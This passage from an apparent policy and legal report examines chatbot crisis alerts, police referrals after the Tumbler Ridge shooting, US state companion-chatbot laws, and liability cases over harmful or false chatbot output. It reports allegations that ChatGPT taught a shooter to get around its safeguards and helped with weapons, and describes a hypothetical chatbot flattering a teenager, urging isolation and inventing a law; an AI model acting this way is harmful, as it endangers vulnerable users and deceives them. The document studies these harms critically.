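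*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an alert for adult users that OpenAI launched in May 2026. A user can name one adult as their contact, and that person has a week to accept. If the monitoring software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to take less than an hour. If they also see a serious risk, OpenAI sends the contact a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in with the user. The message contains no details from the chat.

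The feature is easy to defend on privacy grounds because the user chooses the contact, knows that an alert is possible and can remove the contact at any time. But it doesn't help people who never set it up, including those with nobody to name, who may well be at the greatest risk. An hour is also a long time for someone who has already taken an overdose. And a user who reads "may notify" as "will notify" could wait for a friend who was never alerted.

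Teenagers have less say. If a parent has linked their account to the teenager's, OpenAI may alert the parent when software and staff detect possible signs of acute distress. The parent can't read the conversations and learns only what OpenAI thinks they need to support the teenager's safety. This protects some of the teenager's privacy, but a parent who doesn't know what is wrong can easily say something unhelpful. The alert may also go to a parent who is causing the distress.

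### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

According to Canadian police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 before taking her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account eight months before the attack but had not referred her to the police.

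Her chats had described gun violence, and OpenAI staff debated whether to contact the police, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical account by a law firm, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and leaders overruled those who wanted to report it. OpenAI told journalists that her account did not meet its threshold. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) confirms that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack.

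About two weeks after the attack, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing to a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account under the new criteria. It had also found a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

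The detection arithmetic is a poor defence of the original decision. It explains why a provider can't report everyone its software flags, but human reviewers had already seen this account, and some were worried enough to want to call the police. By then the probability of real danger must have been far above one in a thousand. According to the letter, OpenAI had also worked on the new criteria "several months" before. If the criteria were in force before February, checking old bans against them might have brought this account to the attention of the police before the attack, though it's unclear whether they could have prevented it.

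O'Leary promised to keep strengthening the referral criteria, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, point users to local support and better detect people who return after a ban. Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), published by Engadget, reports that the province sued OpenAI in September for failing to notify the authorities. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of never delivering the reforms it promised.

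The chatbot's own replies are also at issue. An American journalist who obtained some of the chats reported that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026) in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. An amended lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT helped with 3D-printing a high-capacity magazine and wrote elaborate shooting scenarios, as CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* reports. If these accounts are right, the handoff to human help failed well before anyone had to decide whether to contact the police.

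In June the Canadian government introduced a bill that would make chatbot providers disclose their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, and how often they do so. The bill, the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), does not specify when providers must notify the police. The planned regulator would issue guidelines on that, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

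### Privacy, false reports and users who stop confiding

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), or about 15 a week. Even with the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had a year earlier, that is roughly one referral a week for every 50 million people, so the threshold is still very high.

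Some referrals have been useful. A 25-year-old former bank analyst in Florida told ChatGPT he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites *USA Today*, says he was also sending her threatening messages from a series of phone numbers. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies and received eight years' probation.

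A Brazilian case is less clear. The police held a farmer for 54 days on an accusation that he had discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. An officer who read the Florida file noticed the same omission. Courts should want the whole conversation, because a user's messages look different if the chatbot was encouraging him or writing a story with him.

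Al-Sibai wrote on the website Futurism that many people were furious when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might report users to the police. Part of the objection is to the loss of privacy itself, but users who expect to be reported may also stop confiding. If Sam had thought the app might send the police to his house, he might not have written his last message, and no later step could have helped him. OpenAI has also said that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

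虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on the Florida case, compares this to an old problem for therapists, who must sometimes choose between a patient's confidence and a duty to warn a victim. It adds that American law lets companies disclose messages in an emergency but sets no specific standard for when they should. According to the article, OpenAI reports threats to others but not self-harm. This distinction is sensible because a suicidal user can often accept help voluntarily, whereas the target of a threat doesn't know to ask for it. However, an adult who has taken an overdose and has no trusted contact must still call the ambulance themselves.

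Critics of the Canadian bill also fear self-censorship. Section 51 requires the chatbot to direct the user to a crisis service, with no mention of sending the conversation there. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* therefore seems to misread the bill when it says chatbots must refer conversations to crisis services, which might include the police. The worry about the disclosure rule is more reasonable, because a company that has to publish its criteria may feel pressure to report more people.

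Anthropic filed at least nine police reports in 2026 about threats to its own staff and offices, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Five involved threats made in conversations with Claude, and Anthropic gave the police identifying information about those users even when its security staff doubted that the threats were credible. Anyone who receives a threat may report it, so this isn't quite comparable with reporting a danger to a stranger. But Brinsa points out in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) that Anthropic has published no threshold for its referrals, so users can't tell when a dark joke might reach the police.

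OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't said which figures it will contain. The number of referrals alone would be less useful than figures on how many led the police to a real danger, how many were mistaken, and how many people went on to hurt someone after OpenAI decided not to report them.

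## What do laws outside Britain require of chatbot providers?

OpenAI can decide what its safety reports contain, but some American states have begun to legally require crisis figures from chatbot providers. By June 2026, eleven states had passed laws on chatbots that interact with consumers, according to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives the number as twelve but names the same eleven. Neither list includes Utah, Maine or New Hampshire, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counts all three among the states that passed chatbot laws in 2025.

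New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), and California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 take effect on 1 January 2027. California's governor later signed a stricter law on children's use of companion chatbots, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", in September, along with other bills on children's internet use (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). Most of SB 1119's duties begin on 1 July 2027.

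None of these laws depends on whether another user could see a reply, so they cover private conversations with any chatbot that counts as a companion. The Online Safety Act mostly does not cover private conversations.

### When a chatbot counts as a companion

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) has a similar definition but doesn't mention social needs. Neither definition depends on how the provider markets the product, so a general assistant that remembers its users may well qualify.

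New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) and Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) treat a system as a companion only if it simulates a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking emotional questions that the user didn't invite, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The system must do all three. Sam's chatbot did the first and third but mostly agreed with him. If it never asked him an uninvited question about his feelings, its provider could argue that it isn't a companion in either state. That would be perverse, because the chatbot's failure to ask was part of what went wrong.

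New York also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A company that sells a general assistant as a work tool could try to rely on this even if many people confide in it. California's equivalent exemption is much harder to claim because it covers a bot "used only" for such purposes.

Whether a customer service bot is exempt can depend on small differences in a law's wording. Suppose a phone company's support bot remembers that a customer's husband has died and asks how she is coping. California, New York and Oregon exempt bots used only for customer service. The company could claim this exemption, but the customer might argue that asking about her grief isn't customer service. In Washington, a support bot loses its exemption if it sustains a relationship across interactions and produces replies likely to stir the user's emotions.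 This bot seems to do both, whereas a bot that remembered only her phone plan would stay exempt.

Law firms have warned businesses that chatbot laws could cover their assistants. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* gives the example of a hotel concierge bot so likeable that guests keep talking and perhaps book a longer stay. JD Supra's *Oregon SB 1546* suggests that Oregon's law could reach a hospital's patient-engagement bot, a university's tutoring companion or a shop's support portal that follows up on purchases. But Oregon exempts software used solely for education, customer service or supporting patient care in a facility, so that warning seems right only for bots that also serve other purposes.

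State laws could treat Marlow, the hypothetical homework assistant, differently. Washington exempts narrow teaching tools unless they offer open-ended companionship, as Marlow's "older cousin" persona might. Oregon exempts software used solely for education, but the persona could disqualify Marlow there too. California's law has no specific exemption for schoolwork.

### The American duties compared

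| Duty | New York | California SB 243 | California Adam's Law | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell adults it is an AI | At the start (once a day is enough), then every 3 hours | If a reasonable person would be misled | No separate rule | If a reasonable person would think it human | At the start, then every 3 hours |
| Remind minors | Same as adults | Every 3 hours, with a suggested break | Periodically, in suitable language | Every 3 hours, with a suggested break | At the start, then every hour |
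| Respond to a crisis | Refer to a crisis service | Refer to a crisis service | Refer; for an imminent threat, also alert a parent or offer a direct helpline connection | Refer, then intervene further if the user continues | Refer; also covers eating disorders |
| Limit manipulative engagement with minors | No | No | Yes, with default time limits | Yes | Yes |
| Assess risk | No | No | Before launch or a major change | No | No |
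| Publish | Nothing | Crisis protocol; yearly referral figures through a state office | Child safety policy and audit summary | Crisis protocol and yearly referral figures | Crisis protocol and yearly referral figures |
| Penalties and damages | Up to $15,000 a day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional; actual damages for children | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages, possibly trebled |

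The California columns overlap because Adam's Law replaces some of SB 243's duties to children. The statutes differ on when a provider must treat someone as a child. SB 243's duties to minors apply only if the provider knows the user's age. Oregon's law also covers users who the provider has "reason to believe" are minors, and Washington's also covers chatbots directed to minors. Under Adam's Law, the provider must either determine users' ages, normally with data from the phone's operating system or app store, or give everyone the children's protections.

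### Reminders that the chatbot is an AI

The three-hour reminders apply only to continuous use, so they would miss most conversations. Sam talked to his chatbot from Monday to Saturday, but if he did so in twenty short visits, he would never have received one. The notices at the start of a conversation would have reached him, up to once a day in New York and at every new interaction in Washington. California doesn't define a "continuing" interaction, according to *The Rest of the West*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the three West Coast laws. It is unclear whether a few minutes away from the phone would restart the three hours. The persuasion trial by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gives little reason to expect that any of these notices would have much effect on the users who see them.

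California may soon have no reminder rule for children for six months. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes SB 243's duties to known minors, including the three-hour reminder and the rule against sexual images, without giving a date for the deletion. Most Californian laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, but the replacement duties begin on 1 July 2027. Unless another law fills the gap, a provider will owe less to a 14-year-old in California than to one in Oregon during that period. SB 300, which amends the same section, was one candidate, but it was still in committee in July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026).

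In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act originally scheduled this duty for 2 August 2026. Legislators later agreed to amend the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) covers. The European Commission first proposed delaying Article 50's requirement to mark AI-generated content, but not this duty. The article sets no reminder interval, so one clear notice might be enough even for a conversation that lasts months.

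### What must happen in a crisis

All the American statutes in the table require the provider to have a crisis protocol and refer users to a helpline. Some states define a crisis more broadly. MultiState reports that Connecticut and Rhode Island include threats to other people, and that Georgia, like Washington, includes self-harm related to eating disorders.

Oregon's protocol is the most demanding for users of all ages. The provider must use evidence-based methods to detect suicidal thoughts or intent, and give the user both the number of the 988 crisis line and a link to it. If the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after that, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice. This is one of the few duties that depend on what happens over several messages. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law doesn't define the intervention, so a provider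 can't tell whether a more careful reply is enough or whether it must act outside the chat.

Under Adam's Law, a provider that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child must either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It can alert the parent only if this wouldn't put the child at risk of serious harm, and it must tell the child it is doing so. Nobody at the provider has to speak to the child. If the provider has alerted a parent, or knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. Those records cover conversations between the child and the chatbot, so they should include the chatbot's side, which was missing from the material that OpenAI gave the police in Florida and Brazil.

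In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services for comment. If a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, the draft required a person to take over the conversation and the provider to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Most American crisis protocols leave it to the user to involve another person.

A rule like that would need a lot of staff. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% implied that 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each needed half an hour with a person, that would take 600,000 hours a week, or about 15,000 full-time staff. Limiting takeovers to explicit statements would reduce the number but would also leave out Sam, who said only that he was tired of everything.

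### Rules on flattery, romance and time

New York's law has no special rules for children, and SB 243 mainly requires providers to give them reminders and protect them from sexual material. Oregon and Washington go further by regulating the methods used to keep a child talking. Both restrict replies that make children feel guilty for leaving, which the audit of companion apps found to be common. Oregon also restricts rewards meant to maximise the time a child spends with the chatbot.

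Washington's law lists eight manipulative techniques, including excessive praise, imitating a romantic relationship and encouraging children to keep secrets from trusted adults. The one closest to Sam's case is "outputs designed to promote isolation from family or friends". On Thursday his chatbot told him that it would always be there and that he owed his friends nothing. But that reply probably came from the chatbot's general tendency to agree, and nobody designed it to isolate him. If "designed" requires the provider to have intended the effect, the law might not cover most escalating dialogues. A court could instead read "designed" as referring to the reply's evident purpose.

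Adam's Law mostly avoids this problem. Its list covers encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, claiming to understand the child in a special way and flattering the child out of proportion to the context, whether or not anyone designed the chatbot to do these things. It doesn't specifically mention isolation from friends. The provider must take "reasonable measures" to prevent these replies, so one bad message wouldn't necessarily break the law.

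Vague terms may make providers too cautious. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Washington's law doesn't define "excessive praise" or "trusted adult", and that its rule on withholding information may be hard to apply when a family is abusive. A chatbot that always told children to confide in their parents could harm children in such families. California's drafters partly addressed this problem by expressly allowing age-appropriate information about abuse and neglect.

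Adam's Law also sets default limits that only a parent can change. A child may use a companion chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, with push notifications and long-term memory switched off. The daily limit covers all of one provider's companion chatbots, so a child who reaches it could still move to another company's app.

Of the provisions in these statutes, the memory rule comes closest to describing an escalating dialogue. For users aged 16 or over, a provider may leave memory on by default only if it has effective safeguards against the gradual weakening of its child safety measures. This rule would have applied to Sam, who is sixteen. The law's examples of safeguards include preventing memory from reinforcing earlier conversations on risky subjects and limiting multi-turn conversations. The restriction on memory fits Jain and colleagues' finding that a stored profile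 made several models more agreeable.

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Another covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social situation. Both apply whether the distortion is the aim or the effect. The second ban doesn't require one of those techniques, so it may better fit the case of a lonely teenager, although a court would have to decide whether a chatbot that merely agreed with him had exploited his age.

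Australia's codes are closer to Britain's approach. eSafety registered them in September 2025, and since March 2026 they have required companion chatbot providers to keep sexual and self-harm material away from children. Because the codes focus on kinds of material, they are better suited to dealing with an explicit reply than with a chatbot that agrees excessively with a user over a week.

### Assessing risk before launch

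From 1 July 2027, Adam's Law in California will require a provider whose companion chatbots are open to children to assess each new chatbot before releasing it. The provider must also assess any update that materially changes how the chatbot works or performs. In Britain, the provider of a new regulated service has three months after launch to complete its assessment. The annual assessment described in GovBuddy's summary of Adam's Law comes from an earlier draft.

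The assessment concerns harm from a child's use of the chatbot, not particular kinds of content. The harms it covers include reasonably foreseeable physical harm, and severe psychological harm that was reasonably foreseeable for "a reasonable child". A provider would therefore have to consider a conversation like Sam's even if no single reply broke a rule. The phrase "reasonable child", which applies only to psychological harm, is a weakness because a provider might use it to discount the effect on unusually vulnerable children, who are at the greatest risk.

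The provider must describe how it tested for these harms and name the benchmarks and research it consulted. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must explain why. The law doesn't require a multi-turn test, so a provider could comply with this part by testing only single replies, and such tests would probably miss an escalating dialogue.

The enacted version also gives providers a reason to assess risks less thoroughly. An earlier version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), would have required them to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of a covered harm to minors. The final law requires them to take reasonable measures against the risks that their own assessment identifies. A provider that overlooks a risk may have done a poor assessment, but it has no separate duty under this provision to reduce that risk.

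Independent audits could expose a poor risk assessment. The first are due by 1 January 2029, or before launch for chatbots that become public later, and providers must repeat them every two years. But companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, and these probably include the makers of most specialist companion apps. A provider can also avoid both the risk assessment and the audits by banning children, but it must then determine users' ages and publish its method.

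The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess their risks every year, and before they add any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must consider children's rights, users' mental well-being, public health and elections. The duty applies only to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated, so it covers a chatbot inside a designated service but not a small companion app. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok.

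### Counting crisis referrals

California will publish the first official figures on how often chatbot providers refer users to crisis services. From 1 July 2027, providers must report the previous calendar year's referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, so the first reports should cover 2026. Oregon's first reports are due by 31 December 2027, but the law's wording, taken literally, makes them cover 2026 too, when the law wasn't yet in force. If providers follow it, Oregon's figures for 2027 may not appear until late 2028.

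Washington also requires providers to publish the number of referrals on their websites and in their apps, but it doesn't require a separate annual report. Only the lack of an annual report supports Gluck's claim, in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, that the state has no reporting requirement comparable to California's or Oregon's.

A referral count is a poor measure of safety because it could rise when more users are in danger, when detection improves, or when the chatbot starts giving the helpline number to anyone who sounds sad. Only 9% of the users flagged by the detector in the earlier example were in crisis, so a provider that referred all of them would report about eleven referrals for every real crisis. The count would also leave out the 50 people the detector missed. It would be more useful if providers also had to publish the results of checking a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations.

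### Few duties cover false answers

None of the American laws in the table sets a general accuracy requirement for companion chatbots. A provider could comply with all of them even if its chatbot made up Acts of Parliament and gave the wrong voting deadlines.

The exceptions mostly concern what the chatbot says about itself. Washington requires providers to take reasonable measures to stop it from claiming to be human, and Adam's Law extends this to claims of consciousness or emotion made to children. Oregon's broader rule covers material misrepresentations to minors about the chatbot's identity, capabilities or training data. This would probably include a chatbot telling Sam it had alerted his school when it had no means of doing so.

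Adam's Law could also cover the invented "Pupil Disclosure Act" in Sam's conversation. Adam's Law requires providers to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging children from sharing health or safety concerns with a professional or another appropriate adult. The chatbot arguably discouraged Sam from doing so when it told him that counsellors must report everything to his parents. As under the Online Safety Act, the reply would matter because of its effect, not because it was false.

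Other states have dealt with false claims about mental health care. Tennessee's SB 1580 targets misleading statements to the public about what an AI system is and can do, according to Healthcare Law Insights. Illinois and Nevada regulate the use of AI in licensed mental health services. FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* (2026) shows that another Tennessee bill, as enacted, only orders a study, due by 31 January 2027, although some summaries report that the bill made it a felony to train companion AI.

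The Digital Services Act probably does the most about ordinary falsehoods, because designated services must assess risks to elections and public health, and a wrong voting date or dangerous medical advice can contribute to those risks. In March 2024, the Commission asked Bing, Google Search and several social media platforms how they were limiting risks from generative AI, including hallucinations. But the Act addresses large-scale risks, so it does little about an error that misleads one teenager about his school counsellor.

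### Who can enforce the American laws

In New York, only the attorney general can bring a case under the AI companion law. The text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) gives users no right to sue, and penalties go to a suicide prevention fund. Oregon's law instead relies on private lawsuits and has no enforcement by the attorney general, as Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* explains.

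Washington treats a violation of its chatbot law as an unfair or deceptive practice under its Consumer Protection Act. Mayer Brown (2026) says this allows individuals to sue for damages, an injunction and legal costs. The chatbot law doesn't provide statutory damages, a fixed sum that a claimant can receive without proving the size of the loss. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) confirms this, although Gluck's overview says the law does include them. The Consumer Protection Act also requires an injury to the claimant's "business or property". Money wasted on a subscription fits that requirement much better than a teenager's distress does, so a child who can't prove a financial loss may have no claim for damages under this law.

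Adam's Law also weakens some children's claims. Under SB 243, a child who is injured because a provider broke its duties to known minors can recover at least $1,000 per violation. Adam's Law covers far more conduct, but a child must prove actual harm and is not guaranteed a minimum award. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Only public prosecutors can sue over a missing risk assessment.

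The penalties that prosecutors can seek in California could be very large because they depend on the number of children affected. If a provider negligently operated without a crisis protocol for 30 days, New York's maximum penalty would be $450,000, however many people used the chatbot. In California, the maximum for one negligent violation would be $50 million if a court found that 10,000 children had been affected.

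The federal government may try to stop some of these laws. A December 2025 presidential order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The order also threatened to withhold federal funding from states with onerous rules. But it lacks the force of an Act of Congress, so providers still have to obey a state's law unless a court blocks it. Rules on flattery and emotional language are probably more exposed to free speech challenges than rules requiring a notice that the chatbot is an AI, because they restrict what the chatbot can say.

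Congress was considering several chatbot bills in spring 2026, including the GUARD Act and the SAFE Bots Act. In June, MultiState described comprehensive federal AI legislation as stalled. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The orders were part of a study and did not require the companies to change their chatbots.

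## Who is liable when a chatbot's words harm a user?

A fine punishes a provider but doesn't compensate the user. Someone who wants compensation, or an order to make the provider stop, usually has to sue. Some American chatbot laws include a right to sue, but most claimants rely on older, more general rules.

### Six possible claims

The details vary by country, so the table gives only the usual core of each claim.

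| Claim | What the claimant must show | Main difficulty with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misstatement | The company owed a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and the claimant reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss | The provider of a free, general chatbot may owe no such duty |
| Defective product | A product was unreasonably dangerous and the defect caused an injury, often whether or not the company was careless | Software, or the text it produces, may not count as a product |
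| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger and didn't warn of it adequately, and a warning would have prevented the harm | Warnings may not change what users do |
| Defamation | A false and damaging statement about the claimant reached someone else | Nobody at the company wrote the statement or knew about it in advance |
| Consumer protection | The company misled consumers or treated them unfairly, often with a resulting loss | Marketing claims are easier to attack than individual replies |
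| Data protection (EU and UK) | The company processed inaccurate personal data about the claimant, who must also prove damage to receive compensation | The law protects people, not companies, and only covers information about them |

Sam would struggle with all six. He relied on the "Pupil Disclosure Act", which the chatbot had invented, but he lost no money, and courts are reluctant to compensate distress that falls short of a recognised illness. If the chatbot had invented a suspension for one of his teachers, the claim for defamation or inaccurate data would belong to the teacher.

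### A wrong answer about a refund

The best-known case on wrong chatbot advice is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused the refund.

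The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of its website was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

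The decision is sensible but narrow. Air Canada was answering a customer's question about its own fares, whereas a general chatbot often answers questions about other organisations' rules for a user who pays nothing. A small claims decision doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the error may not have been a language model's hallucination.

More recent suits allege much worse harm. A Florida pastor claims that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say that, before their daughter died, the chatbot planned how she should reduce her anti-seizure medication. If these accounts are right, damage will be easy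 to prove, so the parties are likely to argue about duty, reliance and causation.

### Invented facts about real people

The first major American defamation case over a chatbot's output arose after ChatGPT told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after the two sides had exchanged evidence. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the claim as fact, and that Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false.

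Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further with his case against Google. He lists 22 false statements from August to October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault and claims that he has a criminal record. In July, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Google doesn't contend that the statements are true. It assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory.

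That ruling is a limited victory for Starbuck, because at this stage Delaware courts ask only whether a claim could succeed. He is a public figure, so he will eventually have to prove that responsible people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. His best evidence may be the two letters that Google's legal department received before any of the 22 statements appeared.

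Other parts of his case rely on text generated by Google's chatbot. This text allegedly included statements that the chatbot had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. The judge had to treat both claims as possibly true. But a language model can invent a user count as easily as a criminal record, so Google's own records may contradict this evidence.

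Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has clearer evidence of loss. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Wolf River alleges that customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI Overview showed a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million. A federal court sent the case back to the Minnesota courts in January 2026.

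In Germany, a Munich publisher has already won an interim order against Google over an AI Overview that linked it to subscription scams after confusing it with unrelated businesses. The first source cited in the overview was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher. The Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), held in May that the overview was Google's own statement, because Google's system had composed an answer in its own words and included claims that none of the linked pages contained. If Google weren't responsible, the publisher would have had nobody to sue, since the people who wrote those pages had never made the claims.

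The publisher didn't need to prove fault, but it was seeking an order to stop, not damages. Vetrugno (2026) points out in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the case involved an ordinary falsehood but an unusual theory of direct liability. Google said it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (2026) reports that a Berlin court took the opposite view in June, though in a different context, and treated AI Overviews as another form of search result.

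The publisher couldn't use the EU's data protection law, which protects only natural persons. The privacy group noyb has filed complaints under that law on behalf of individuals. In 2024 it complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong birthday for a public figure, and that OpenAI had said it could block the information but not correct it. A second complaint, in 2025, concerned a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children, alongside true details of his life. These complaints went to regulators, which can order a correction or impose a fine, but a claimant who wants compensation must go to court.

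### How disclaimers have fared

OpenAI's warnings about errors helped it defend against Walters's claim. The evidence showed that the journalist had received the warnings, which made it harder to argue that a reasonable reader would believe the output.

In Delaware, Google relied on that result, but the judge had no evidence of which warning Google had shown to whom, and left the question for later. Starbuck also alleges that Google knew about the problem and did nothing. Walters could not show this about OpenAI.

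In Munich, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. LG München I replied that a speaker is normally liable for a false statement even if further research could disprove it. The overview made sense on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court noted that AI Overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

Air Canada's link to the correct page didn't protect it from liability either. The airline tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal a copy, so the case doesn't show what effect a well-drafted disclaimer would have had.

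A general warning seems to protect a company most when the reader had reason to doubt the statement, and least when the company already knew about a specific error. It is also a poor defence to an injury claim. In Britain, a business can't use a contract term or notice to exclude its liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence.

### Garcia and the line between product and speech

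The leading case on escalating dialogues ended without a trial. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship, according to AP's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. His death helped prompt Ofcom's 2024 letter.

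The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as speech. In May 2025 the judge rejected that argument "at least for now", as AP put it. The judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, including wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, but, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025), dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

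The judge also decided that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

This distinction works well for app features such as a missing age check, but not for sycophancy. A developer creates sycophancy through training, which looks like a design choice, but it appears only in what the chatbot writes. If Sam sued, he would argue that the chatbot was defectively designed to favour agreement over asking questions. The provider would answer that he was objecting to the sentence "this makes complete sense".

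The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But its preamble excludes information itself, so companies may still argue that a harmful reply is information rather than a product defect.

Garcia and the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026 (*How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*). No court therefore decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Setzer's death, or whether the free speech defence would have succeeded at a later stage.

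### Raine and the later suits against OpenAI

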